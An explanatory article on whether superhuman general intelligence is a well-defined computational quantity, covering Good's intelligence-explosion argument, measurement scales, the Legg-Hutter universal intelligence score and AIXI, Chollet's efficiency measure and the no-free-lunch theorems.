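# Doubts that superhuman general intelligence is a well-defined computational quantity

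## What exactly do the skeptics doubt?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), general intelligence means the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence is one far more capable than people. Forecasts about such systems usually treat intelligence as a single quantity that a computer can have more or less of. Some philosophers, computer scientists and biologists object to this. Their objections differ considerably, and both sides of the debate often respond to one objection as if it were another.

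### Where the idea of an amount comes in

Most of these forecasts go back to an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, a rapid, self-reinforcing growth in capability that leaves human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces an earlier version of Good's argument to 1959 and quotes Turing predicting in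 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

Good's definition compares a machine with a person, activity by activity, and requires the machine to win every time, without specifying an amount of anything. Amounts enter when he discusses cost. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on television that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already compared the costs of machines at different levels. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than one with that of a small lizard, and a small percentage on top of that would buy "the baby Newton and better".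 He gave no unit of intelligence, but he did propose a unit of worth to the world, the "megakeynes". It equals a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth someone had put at 100,000 million pounds or more.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public, makes the same move. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition that *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes as the starting point of the book's whole case. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* has "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Both wordings go field by field, as Good's did. But the book also contains an equation, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence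 6* reproduce:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power ($O$) is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance ($R$) is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence ($I$) changes at the rate $dI/dt = O/R$. This requires $I$ to be a number, because a list of fields has no rate of change.

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, likewise describes an explosion to "ever-greater levels of intelligence". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, observes that the most natural reading of Good's claim assumes an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies coherently to machines. So there is a gap between the definitions and the argument built on them, since someone could accept that a machine might beat every person at everything and still ask what the $I$ in the equation stands for.

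### Four claims that run together

Good's price list, from lizard to Newton, presupposes that intelligence is one quantity. If it is, a single number could express how intelligent a thing is, and we could rank any two minds by comparing their numbers. Several skeptics deny that intelligence is one quantity. The best-known popular statement of their view is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised the same doubt in a review of Bostrom's book, and the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel have since argued for it at length.

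Even if people do differ along a single line, it is a further claim that *intelligence can be defined for any system without arbitrary choices*, whether the system is a person, an octopus or a chess program. Somebody has to decide which tasks count and how much. Suppose program A scores 9 on translation and 3 on chess, and program B scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, A wins 12 to 11, but if chess counts double, B wins 17 to 15. To claim that intelligence is well defined for every system is to claim that some weighting is the right one, or that the choice makes little difference. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, raises this doubt when he calls human intelligence itself specialized.

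Turing recognized a related difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and avoided it. If ordinary usage settled the meaning of "think", he argued, a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think, which he considered absurd. He asked instead whether a machine could answer typed questions as a person would. This question doesn't require a definition of "think", but it makes resemblance to people the standard, so it offers no way to score a machine that is far better than people.

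Forecasts of superintelligence also depend on a third claim, that *intelligence extends well beyond the human level*. In 1962, Good took seriously the possibility of a "ceiling": a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organize, much as a company or a country can grow too large. He found other explanations for the limits of human brains more acceptable, such as that a bigger head would make people top-heavy, and he thought it "odds on" that machines face no ceiling. Kelly and Davis both question the assumption that intelligence can increase without limit, but forecasters don't need an assumption that strong. Most of the forecast would still hold if the ceiling were far above the best human scientists.

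"Human level" is also hard to define. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group that worked through Bostrom's book, asks in its notes what a machine must match people at, and which people. If the test is replacing most workers in their jobs, farm machinery passed it long ago, since almost everyone used to work in farming. Nobody means that by human-level AI, but finding a better definition takes some work.

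The last claim is that *intelligence belongs to computations*, so a machine would be intelligent simply because it ran the right program. Computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, supports this claim directly. The philosopher John Searle, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the biologist Johannes Jaeger reject the claim, each on different grounds. People often group the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij with them, but she and her colleagues can accept that thinking is computation. They deny that anyone could feasibly produce a human-like mind by training a machine on data.

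### What kind of quantity?

A scalar is a quantity that a single number expresses, such as height, so any two people can be ranked by height. Apartments are harder to rank. If one is larger and another is cheaper, neither is better overall until somebody decides how much a square meter is worth. A third apartment that is larger and cheaper than both is better than either on those two counts. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, in which some pairs can be compared and others cannot because each is better in some respect. To compare minds A and B, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be their scores on task $i$. A ranks at least as high as B if $a_i \geq b_i$ for every task. If A leads on some tasks and B on others, the two are incomparable. A partial order is enough for Good's definition of ultraintelligence, since his machine leads on every task, but it is not enough for his price list.

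How much we can learn from a measurement depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the types their usual names in 1946, and three of them matter here.

- On an ordinal scale only the order has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal: second place comes after first, but the places alone do not reveal whether the gap was a second or an hour.
- On an interval scale differences have meaning too. Temperature in Celsius is the standard case. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68.
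- On a ratio scale "twice as much" has meaning as well. A four-kilogram bag weighs twice as much as a two-kilogram bag, and it still does in pounds.

Claims about superintelligence require different kinds of scale, though writers rarely mention this. "Smarter than any human" requires only that intelligences can be ranked. Thorstad collects some stronger claims. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. This compares two gaps, so it requires at least an interval scale. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers who defend the explosion hypothesis, set their minimum target at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. That is a factor of a hundred to a thousand, which requires a ratio scale.

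Growth raises the same issue. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, on which a rise from 1 to 2 units equals a rise from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, on which it equals a rise from 2 to 3. Relative growth makes sense only on a ratio scale, absolute growth needs at least an interval scale, and neither makes sense on an ordinal scale. For example, if five generations of machine score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their progress looks like an explosion. Relabeling the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 keeps the machines in the same order but makes the progress look steady. If the scores show only order, both descriptions are equally correct. A forecaster who speaks of accelerating intelligence therefore needs to explain why the gaps between scores mean something, since knowing that each machine is smarter than the last establishes only their order.

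### Two senses of "computational"

The phrase "computational quantity" can mean either a number that somebody could calculate or a property that computations have. Average income in France is a computational quantity only in the first sense, because a computer can calculate it but it isn't a property of programs. The number of steps a program takes before it stops is a computational quantity in the second sense, and whether anyone can calculate it depends on an exact definition of calculating.

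Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealized device with a head that reads an endless tape one square at a time. It follows a finite table of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and the rule specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Something is computable if a Turing machine can reach the right answer for every input after finitely many steps. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that a person could follow with pencil and paper but a Turing machine could not. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other machine when given a coded description of it. There are infinitely many universal machines, each in effect with its own programming language.

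Turing also showed that some well-defined questions have no computable answer. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program stops on any given input. Then a programmer could write a second program, D, which takes a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. When D is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Therefore no general procedure can return the number of steps every program takes, or correctly report that it never stops, even though the step count depends only on the computation itself. Uncomputability rules out only an exact procedure that works in every case. Many individual programs are easy to settle, and some uncomputable quantities can be approximated.

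So either sense can hold without the other, and a skeptic may have either in mind. A skeptic who doubts that there is a number to calculate is doubting the quantity. Searle and Jaeger ask whether minds and programs are the same sort of thing, and a good formula for test performance would not change their view. Penrose combines the two senses by arguing that human mathematical understanding involves something uncomputable, and therefore that no computer running a program could have it.

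### Who doubts what

| Skeptic | Claim in doubt | The doubt in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | One quantity; extends well beyond people | Minds vary along many dimensions, none of them endless |
| Davis | One quantity; extends well beyond people | Bostrom assumes a one-dimensional quantity with no upper limit |
| LeCun | Definable without arbitrary choices | Human intelligence is specialized, so "general" depends on the tasks counted |
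| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | One quantity | A system can be far above people at some tasks and far below at others |
| Searle | Belongs to computations | Running a program is not enough for understanding |
| Penrose | Belongs to computations | Mathematical insight goes beyond any algorithm |
| Jaeger | Belongs to computations | Living things cope with the world in ways no algorithm captures |
| Van Rooij | None of the four directly | Producing a human-like mind by training is computationally infeasible |

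These positions are more independent of one another than the debate suggests. Searle could accept that a machine outperforms every living person at every task without changing his position, because he denies that performance amounts to understanding. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually. A psychologist might think that human intelligence is one quantity without knowing how to extend it to an octopus. The claim about room above the human level is the least independent, since "beyond" presupposes a ranking, though a partial order is enough.

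A skeptic can also accept the concept and reject the forecast. Thorstad calls the doubts about general intelligence "well taken", but grants the concept for the sake of argument so that he can attack the assumption that intelligence will grow fast for long enough. He makes an exception when defenders of the hypothesis say that machine intelligence grew by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years. There he thinks it fair to ask what notion of intelligence could make that figure true and still useful to their argument. He also points out that Chalmers may have a way to restate the case without general intelligence.

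Writers who worry about AI risk tend to group these doubts with the view that advanced AI is nothing to worry about. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classifies dozens of objections, with separate entries for "Superintelligence is Impossible", "Self-Improvement is Impossible" and "AI Can't be Conscious", but none concerns whether intelligence is a single quantity. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey*, discuss the related view that intelligence is a messy collection of task-specific tricks with no crisp formula behind it. They reply that a machine that mastered those tricks would still be dangerous. That is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from the lack of a formula. But in making it they concede the skeptic's point about the formula, and the reply doesn't explain what the $I$ in Bostrom's equation measures.

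Good separated the question of whether machine intelligence has a ceiling from the question of how useful machines could be. He wrote in 1962 that if there were a ceiling, people might have to settle for machines that are "merely fantastically useful", with a little intelligence and an immense memory. He expected even those to translate languages, write rather uninspired music and poetry at great speed, and transform scientific research and trade.

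## Has anyone written down intelligence as a single number?

Several researchers have, and the best-known formula is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a number that would apply to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ wouldn't work because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people, with the average set at 100. IQ tests also assume that the test-taker has more than a set of tricks for answering IQ questions. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes how Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs in 2003 that scored about as well on IQ tests as a person would.

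### Building the score

Legg and Hutter first defined intelligence in words, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They distilled this definition from the many that psychologists and computer scientists had offered. Each part of the formula represents a part of the definition.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, the agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment $\mu$ is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so a person pressing keys on a keyboard counts as an agent.

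The reward replaces a stated goal, since nobody can explain to a dog or a simple program what it is supposed to do. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

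The next step is to add up the rewards, but which agent scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly settles on a method that earns 0.9 per turn. Another experiments for 80 turns, earning 0.2 each time, and from then on earns 1. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then somebody has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter wanted no such setting in their definition, so they admitted only environments whose rewards never total more than 1. The agent's expected total reward, written $V_\mu^\pi$, then lies between 0 and 1. The trade-off between early and late reward remains, but it is now built into each environment.

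Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to be every computable environment, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so giving them all the same weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler environments more weight. They defend this with an IQ-test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? People usually answer 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and examiners mark it as correct. Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is known as Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter wanted agents that follow it to do well on average.

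To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen universal Turing machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. An environment of complexity $K(\mu)$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. The Legg-Hutter score is the weighted sum of the agent's results:

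$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. An environment could behave in an extremely complicated way and still give full reward whatever the agent does. It would be easy but have a tiny weight.

The arithmetic is simple if we pretend that only two environments exist.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent P earns | Agent Q earns |
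|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

P scores $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.2 = 0.475$. Q scores $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.125 \times 0.8 = 0.25$. The two agents tie at 0.55 on a plain average, so P leads only because of the weights. A partial order would leave P and Q unranked, but the Legg-Hutter score ranks every pair of agents. The ranking could change with the choice of universal Turing machine, because that choice changes the lengths of the shortest programs, which determine the weights.

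### What Legg and Hutter claimed for it

Legg and Hutter claimed that the formula captures machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense, on one absolute scale, without reference to any species or culture. As evidence, they worked through a series of simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, because it can only play chess, and the formula gives little weight to environments as complex as chess. An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. Remembering the previous two turns as well raises its score further, because it can then learn patterns such as "alternate between up and down". Looking two turns ahead also helps, for example in an environment modeled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small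 reward each turn, while climbing earns nothing until the ride down, which gives sixteen times the reward of a rest. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

These comparisons come out as most people would expect, but they cover only very simple agents. Legg and Hutter admit that for more complex agents it is usually hard to prove which scores higher. They could not determine where humans would score. They note that much of the human brain deals with information from human senses, so people might not score that high compared with some learning algorithms. Because the human level is unknown, it is hard to use the score to define "beyond human".

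Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They also accept that a machine could earn a high score by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table. They don't mind, because they want a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments, however it works.

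No agent can score more than 1, which matters for the stronger claims about superintelligence. The limit exists because the programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1. In the example with two environments the limit is 0.625, so no agent could beat P's 0.475 by as much as a third. Loosemore and Goertzel's target of a hundred to a thousand times the human level would make sense on this scale only if people score below 0.01. The zero point is also doubtful. Some environments give a reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that acts at random scores more than zero, and twice the score need not mean twice the intelligence.

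### AIXI and why nobody can calculate the score

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. Hutter described it in 2001, some years before the formula. AIXI treats every computable environment as one it might be in and gives each a starting weight of $2^{-K}$. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's weight by the probability of that observation in that environment. Then it calculates the expected reward of every plan across all possible futures and takes the first action of the best plan.

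In the world that contains only A and B, AIXI would start out favoring A by four to one. Suppose A opens with a green light one time in ten and B nine times in ten, and the light is green. A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and B's from 0.125 to 0.1125. AIXI now favors B by nine to four and plans accordingly, while still allowing for A. If it is in A, an agent built only for A would do better. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher weighted average reward across all environments.

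AIXI, a theoretically perfect agent, gets the top score by design, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from a ranking that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. Hutter also proved that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in any environment where a general-purpose agent can achieve this. That theorem is better evidence than AIXI's top rank that the score measures something worth having.

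Nobody can build AIXI or calculate the score, because no program can work out $K$ for every input. Suppose one could. Then someone could write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program would need only a few thousand bits, but it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print. The contradiction shows that the first program cannot exist. The obvious method, trying all programs from the shortest upward, fails because some programs never stop and, as Turing proved, no program can always tell which ones. AIXI needs $K$ for its starting weights, so it can't be computed either. Even if $K were supplied, AIXI would have far too many possible futures to consider.

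The score is still well defined, like the step counts of programs that may never stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can produce estimates that approach the true value, but in general nobody can determine how close they are.

### How far the approximations have got

The earliest usable test of this kind, the C-test, predates the formula. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published it in 1998. It asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). They rated each question's difficulty using a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time, which makes it computable. People who took the test got plausible results, but the computation needed to rate questions grows steeply. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity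 of one 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. Legg and Hutter also object that the C-test involves no interaction, so it cannot test whether someone explores well or plans ahead.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive intelligence test in 2010, intended for any system, even extraterrestrial life. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. It draws environments at random instead of trying to cover them all.

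Legg and Veness built their own test on the same idea. They wrote environments in BF, a programming language with just eight symbols, by drawing symbols at random until a program was complete. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the sampling supplies the weighting and nobody has to calculate $K$. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one turn, which removed the programs that never stop. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that random behavior averages out to zero.

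Most agents faced 10,000 such programs. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected, from one that acts at random, through several simple learners, to MC-AIXI, a cut-down version of AIXI that fits on a real computer. MC-AIXI did relatively worse in shorter runs because it learns slowly. Small changes to the setup had little effect on the results. Legg and Veness caution that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is the correct one, and that they had tried only one programming language. They also examined some of the environments, and found the very short programs dull and many of those with 30 symbols incomprehensible.

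No person took that test, but Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with a program, using small random environments of three to nine states. The people did no better than a very simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in this test suited algorithms, which would make random environments a poor guide to what people are good at. Or people may really have modest Legg-Hutter scores, as Legg and Hutter had suggested they might. Neither explanation would help a forecaster measure how far above people a machine is.

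### DeepMind's continuum

Legg and Hutter returned to the score in 2026, in a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, written with twelve co-authors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) was first published in June, and the current third version is dated November 2026. It defines three levels.

- AGI is a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first one to be superhuman at many tasks already, as current models are.
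- ASI (artificial superintelligence) outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in all domains of human interest. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, doesn't count, because it is superhuman in only one domain. An ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.
- Universal AI is the theoretical limit, an agent that maximizes the Legg-Hutter score. AIXI defines it formally. Real systems can approach it from below but never reach it.

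To make the second level more concrete, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat such a group and need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because otherwise the experts could always match an ASI by first building one.

Only Universal AI is defined by the score. AGI and ASI are defined by comparing a machine with people, task by task, as Good and Bostrom did. Genewein and colleagues argue that because the score can take any value along a continuous range, nobody has to say exactly where AGI or ASI begins. It is enough that the two lie far apart on the scale. They add that known methods of approximating AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, which suggests a continuous path upward.

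This shows that a scale exists in theory, but it doesn't show that AGI and ASI are far apart on it. Suppose the simplest environment that rewards running a company well has a complexity of 1,000 bits. Its weight is then $2^{-1000}$, a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros. A machine that manages companies better than any group of people would gain almost no score for that ability. The same is true of every other complex task that people care about, so two machines could differ enormously in usefulness but have nearly the same score. An ASI might well be better at simple environments too, but the definition of ASI doesn't require it.

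Genewein and colleagues concede a good deal, writing that their use of the score is "not literal" and serves to give the discussion a formal grounding. They acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. They suggest limiting the tasks to those of current or future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. But a strict limit would void many of the proofs about AIXI, and either remedy puts human interests into a measure that Legg and Hutter recommended in 2007 for being free of them. The choice of universal Turing machine, which theorists often treat as irrelevant, may matter in practice. Even if the score rises smoothly with computing power, the abilities of real systems may be uneven.

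They also acknowledge that the theory is far from working AI. Brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains, more refined versions remain impractical, and the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They do see a connection, since a language model learns by predicting text, and predicting all kinds of data well is most of what AIXI does. This offers some support for the idea that present methods could lead to much more capable AI, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". No one knows how to design a finite test of general superhuman intelligence, as opposed to a collection of separate tasks. So nineteen years after the formula appeared, we still have no practical way to place a current AI model on DeepMind's continuum.

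### Chollet's rival definition

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a different measure. Chollet objects to tests of skill because developers can raise a system's skill with more training data or built-in knowledge. According to ARC Prize, which now runs his benchmark, unlimited amounts of either let developers raise performance as far as they like, which hides how well the system copes with anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a given range of tasks. The definition also includes three other factors.

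- *Priors* are what the system already knows about a task before it starts.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond what the system could practice. It is low if the best solution for the practice examples also works in the test, and high if the test requires something new.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) sums up the idea as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that it took. The full formula averages over tasks and ways of learning them, but for a single task its core is

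$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two systems reach the same level at a new card game, with a generalization difficulty of 0.4. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, which gives $0.4 / 0.4 = 1$. The second had priors of 0.2 and needed experience of 1.4, which gives $0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25$. They play equally well, but the first counts as four times as intelligent at this game.

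The Legg-Hutter score contains no such division. Legg and Hutter point out that it does reward fast learning, because a slow learner misses reward in the meantime, but an agent that knows everything from the start misses none. A gigantic table of answers would get an excellent Legg-Hutter score and a very poor one from Chollet, since all its skill consists of priors. Legg and Hutter would agree with Chollet about the rat with the small brain, because his ratio doesn't include brain size. They would disagree if the rat had reached the human level on much less experience, because Chollet would then have to call it more intelligent than a person.

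Legg and Hutter also disagree with Chollet over which tasks should count. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment so as not to favor any species, while Chollet prefers to favor people openly. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020) explains that he wants tests that assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which includes elementary geometry, arithmetic, physics, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. If all test-takers start with about the same priors, differences in their results depend more on learning. Chollet designed his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on this principle, and its successors are now among the main benchmarks for AI progress.

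However, his number is always relative to a chosen range of tasks, so it gives no absolute scale from fly to superintelligence. No one can calculate it exactly either, because the formal version relies on the same kind of complexity as the Legg-Hutter score. Intelligence may also involve more than efficiency. In *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a dialogue between a questioner and an expert, the expert accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

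ARC Prize bases its definition of AGI on Chollet's measure, defining it as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. DeepMind's definition is based only on performance. A machine that outperformed every team of experts at every task would therefore meet DeepMind's standard for ASI, but it would not count as AGI under ARC Prize's definition if it had needed vastly more experience than a person to learn each skill.

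## Does the number depend on which problems are counted?

Legg and Hutter ruled out equal weights because there are infinitely many computable environments. Equal weights cause a different difficulty even when the list of problems is finite. In 1996 the theorist David Wolpert proved that if every possible learning problem counts equally, all learners do equally well on average. A year later he and William Macready proved a matching result for search, where the task is to find the best item among many. Skeptics often use these results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, to argue that no intelligence can be general.

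### Why equal weights make all learners equal

Suppose four kinds of mushroom grow in a wood, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. Someone has tried the first two, and both were edible. A learner has to predict whether each of the other two is edible. The table shows how many predictions each of three learners gets right in each of the four possible cases.

| Truth about the last two | Learner guesses "both edible" | Learner guesses "neither edible" | Learner guesses "only the third" |
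|---|---|---|---|
| Both edible | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the third edible | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the fourth edible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither edible | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every learner averages one right out of two, the same as a coin toss, because each of the four possibilities fits the first two mushrooms equally well. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short proof of the general case in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. With ten possible labels, as in reading handwritten digits, every method gets nine out of ten unseen cases wrong on average. They also point out that the assumption is strange. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, equal weights make it as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

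The search theorem has equally odd consequences. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, notes that a program looking for the lowest point in a landscape does no better by heading downhill than by heading uphill, averaged over all possible landscapes. Scientists often choose between learning methods by testing each one on data they held back and keeping the best one, but Wolpert notes that keeping the worst one works just as well when averaged over all possible problems.

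Wolpert doesn't claim that the real world is like this. He uses equal weights as a tool for finding out what makes a method work, and his answer is a sum over problems:

$$\text{expected result} = \sum_f P(f) \times (\text{result on problem } f)$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that problem $f$ comes up. It includes all the information about the world and doesn't depend on the method, so a method does well only if it suits the problems that are likely to come up. The Legg-Hutter score is also a weighted sum, with $2^{-K}$ in place of $P(f)$.

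Unequal weights make some learners better than others. Suppose mushrooms in this wood tend to be alike, so that "both edible" is true half the time and each of the other three possibilities is true one time in six. The learner that guesses "both edible" averages 1.33 correct guesses out of two, and the one that guesses "neither edible" averages 0.67.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real data have this kind of structure. The chance that a long, randomly drawn string of bits can be produced by a program at least 11 bits shorter is below one in a thousand. Under equal weights, nearly all data would be this patternless, and nobody could learn anything from them. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to label photographs, then used the networks to compress the labels. The compressed labels took up much less space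 than the originals, even with the network included, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random.

Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks also favor simple patterns, even in data the networks were not designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images with no recognizable content, and networks designed for photographs still learned from them. GPT-3, an early large language model, was much more likely to produce simple number sequences than complex ones, and untrained language models with random settings also favored simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one kind of learner can do well in many fields, and they point out that a single design, the transformer, has replaced many specialized programs. One weakness of this evidence is that people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so datasets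 may be simpler than the world they come from.

Wolpert would not count any of this as a refutation. In his view, people who argue from simplicity assume a particular set of weights and then show that some methods do better under it, which the theorems allow. Showing that some problems are more common than others also isn't enough, because the method has to suit the common ones. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some method beats guessing when simple problems are more likely, but they call this result "extremely weak".

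Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact conditions under which all search methods perform equally well on average. The problems must be equally likely, and the set of problems must be closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any problem in the set gives another problem in the set. For example, a set that contains a map of the Alps would also have to contain every map that rearranges the same heights. They think the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such a set. The theorems therefore don't rule out a learner that is good at everything people care about, but we can't call one learner better than another until we specify which problems count.

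### Are people general or specialized?

LeCun has long argued that human intelligence is not general. He told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term AGI because people are highly specialized (Currin 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). In December 2025 he repeated the claim more bluntly on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

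According to LeCun, people seem general to themselves only because they consider just the problems they can imagine. His main example is chess, which computers play far better than people because people don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems, that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and large AI models roughly met this condition. As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

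LeCun is right that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Suppose a rule sorts things into two groups using 60 yes-or-no features. There are $2^{60}$ combinations of features, so writing down a typical rule takes about a billion billion bits, or 144,000 terabytes, which is more than any brain could hold. But no computer that anyone could build would hold more than a tiny fraction of all such rules either, and nearly all of them are random lists with no pattern to learn. If failing to memorize random lists makes people specialized, then every finite system is specialized, and the word "specialized" no longer distinguishes a person from a chess program.

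Chess is a better example because it has plenty of structure and people care about it. Even the best human players fall far short of what is possible in chess, but that is little evidence about how many different tasks people can learn. Hassabis's examples are better evidence on that question, because people can design airliners even though their ancestors never needed to do so to survive.

Hassabis's own definition is too broad, though. A laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, so it is as general as a brain in the Turing machine sense. A system either has this property or lacks it, so it can't show that one system is more intelligent than another.

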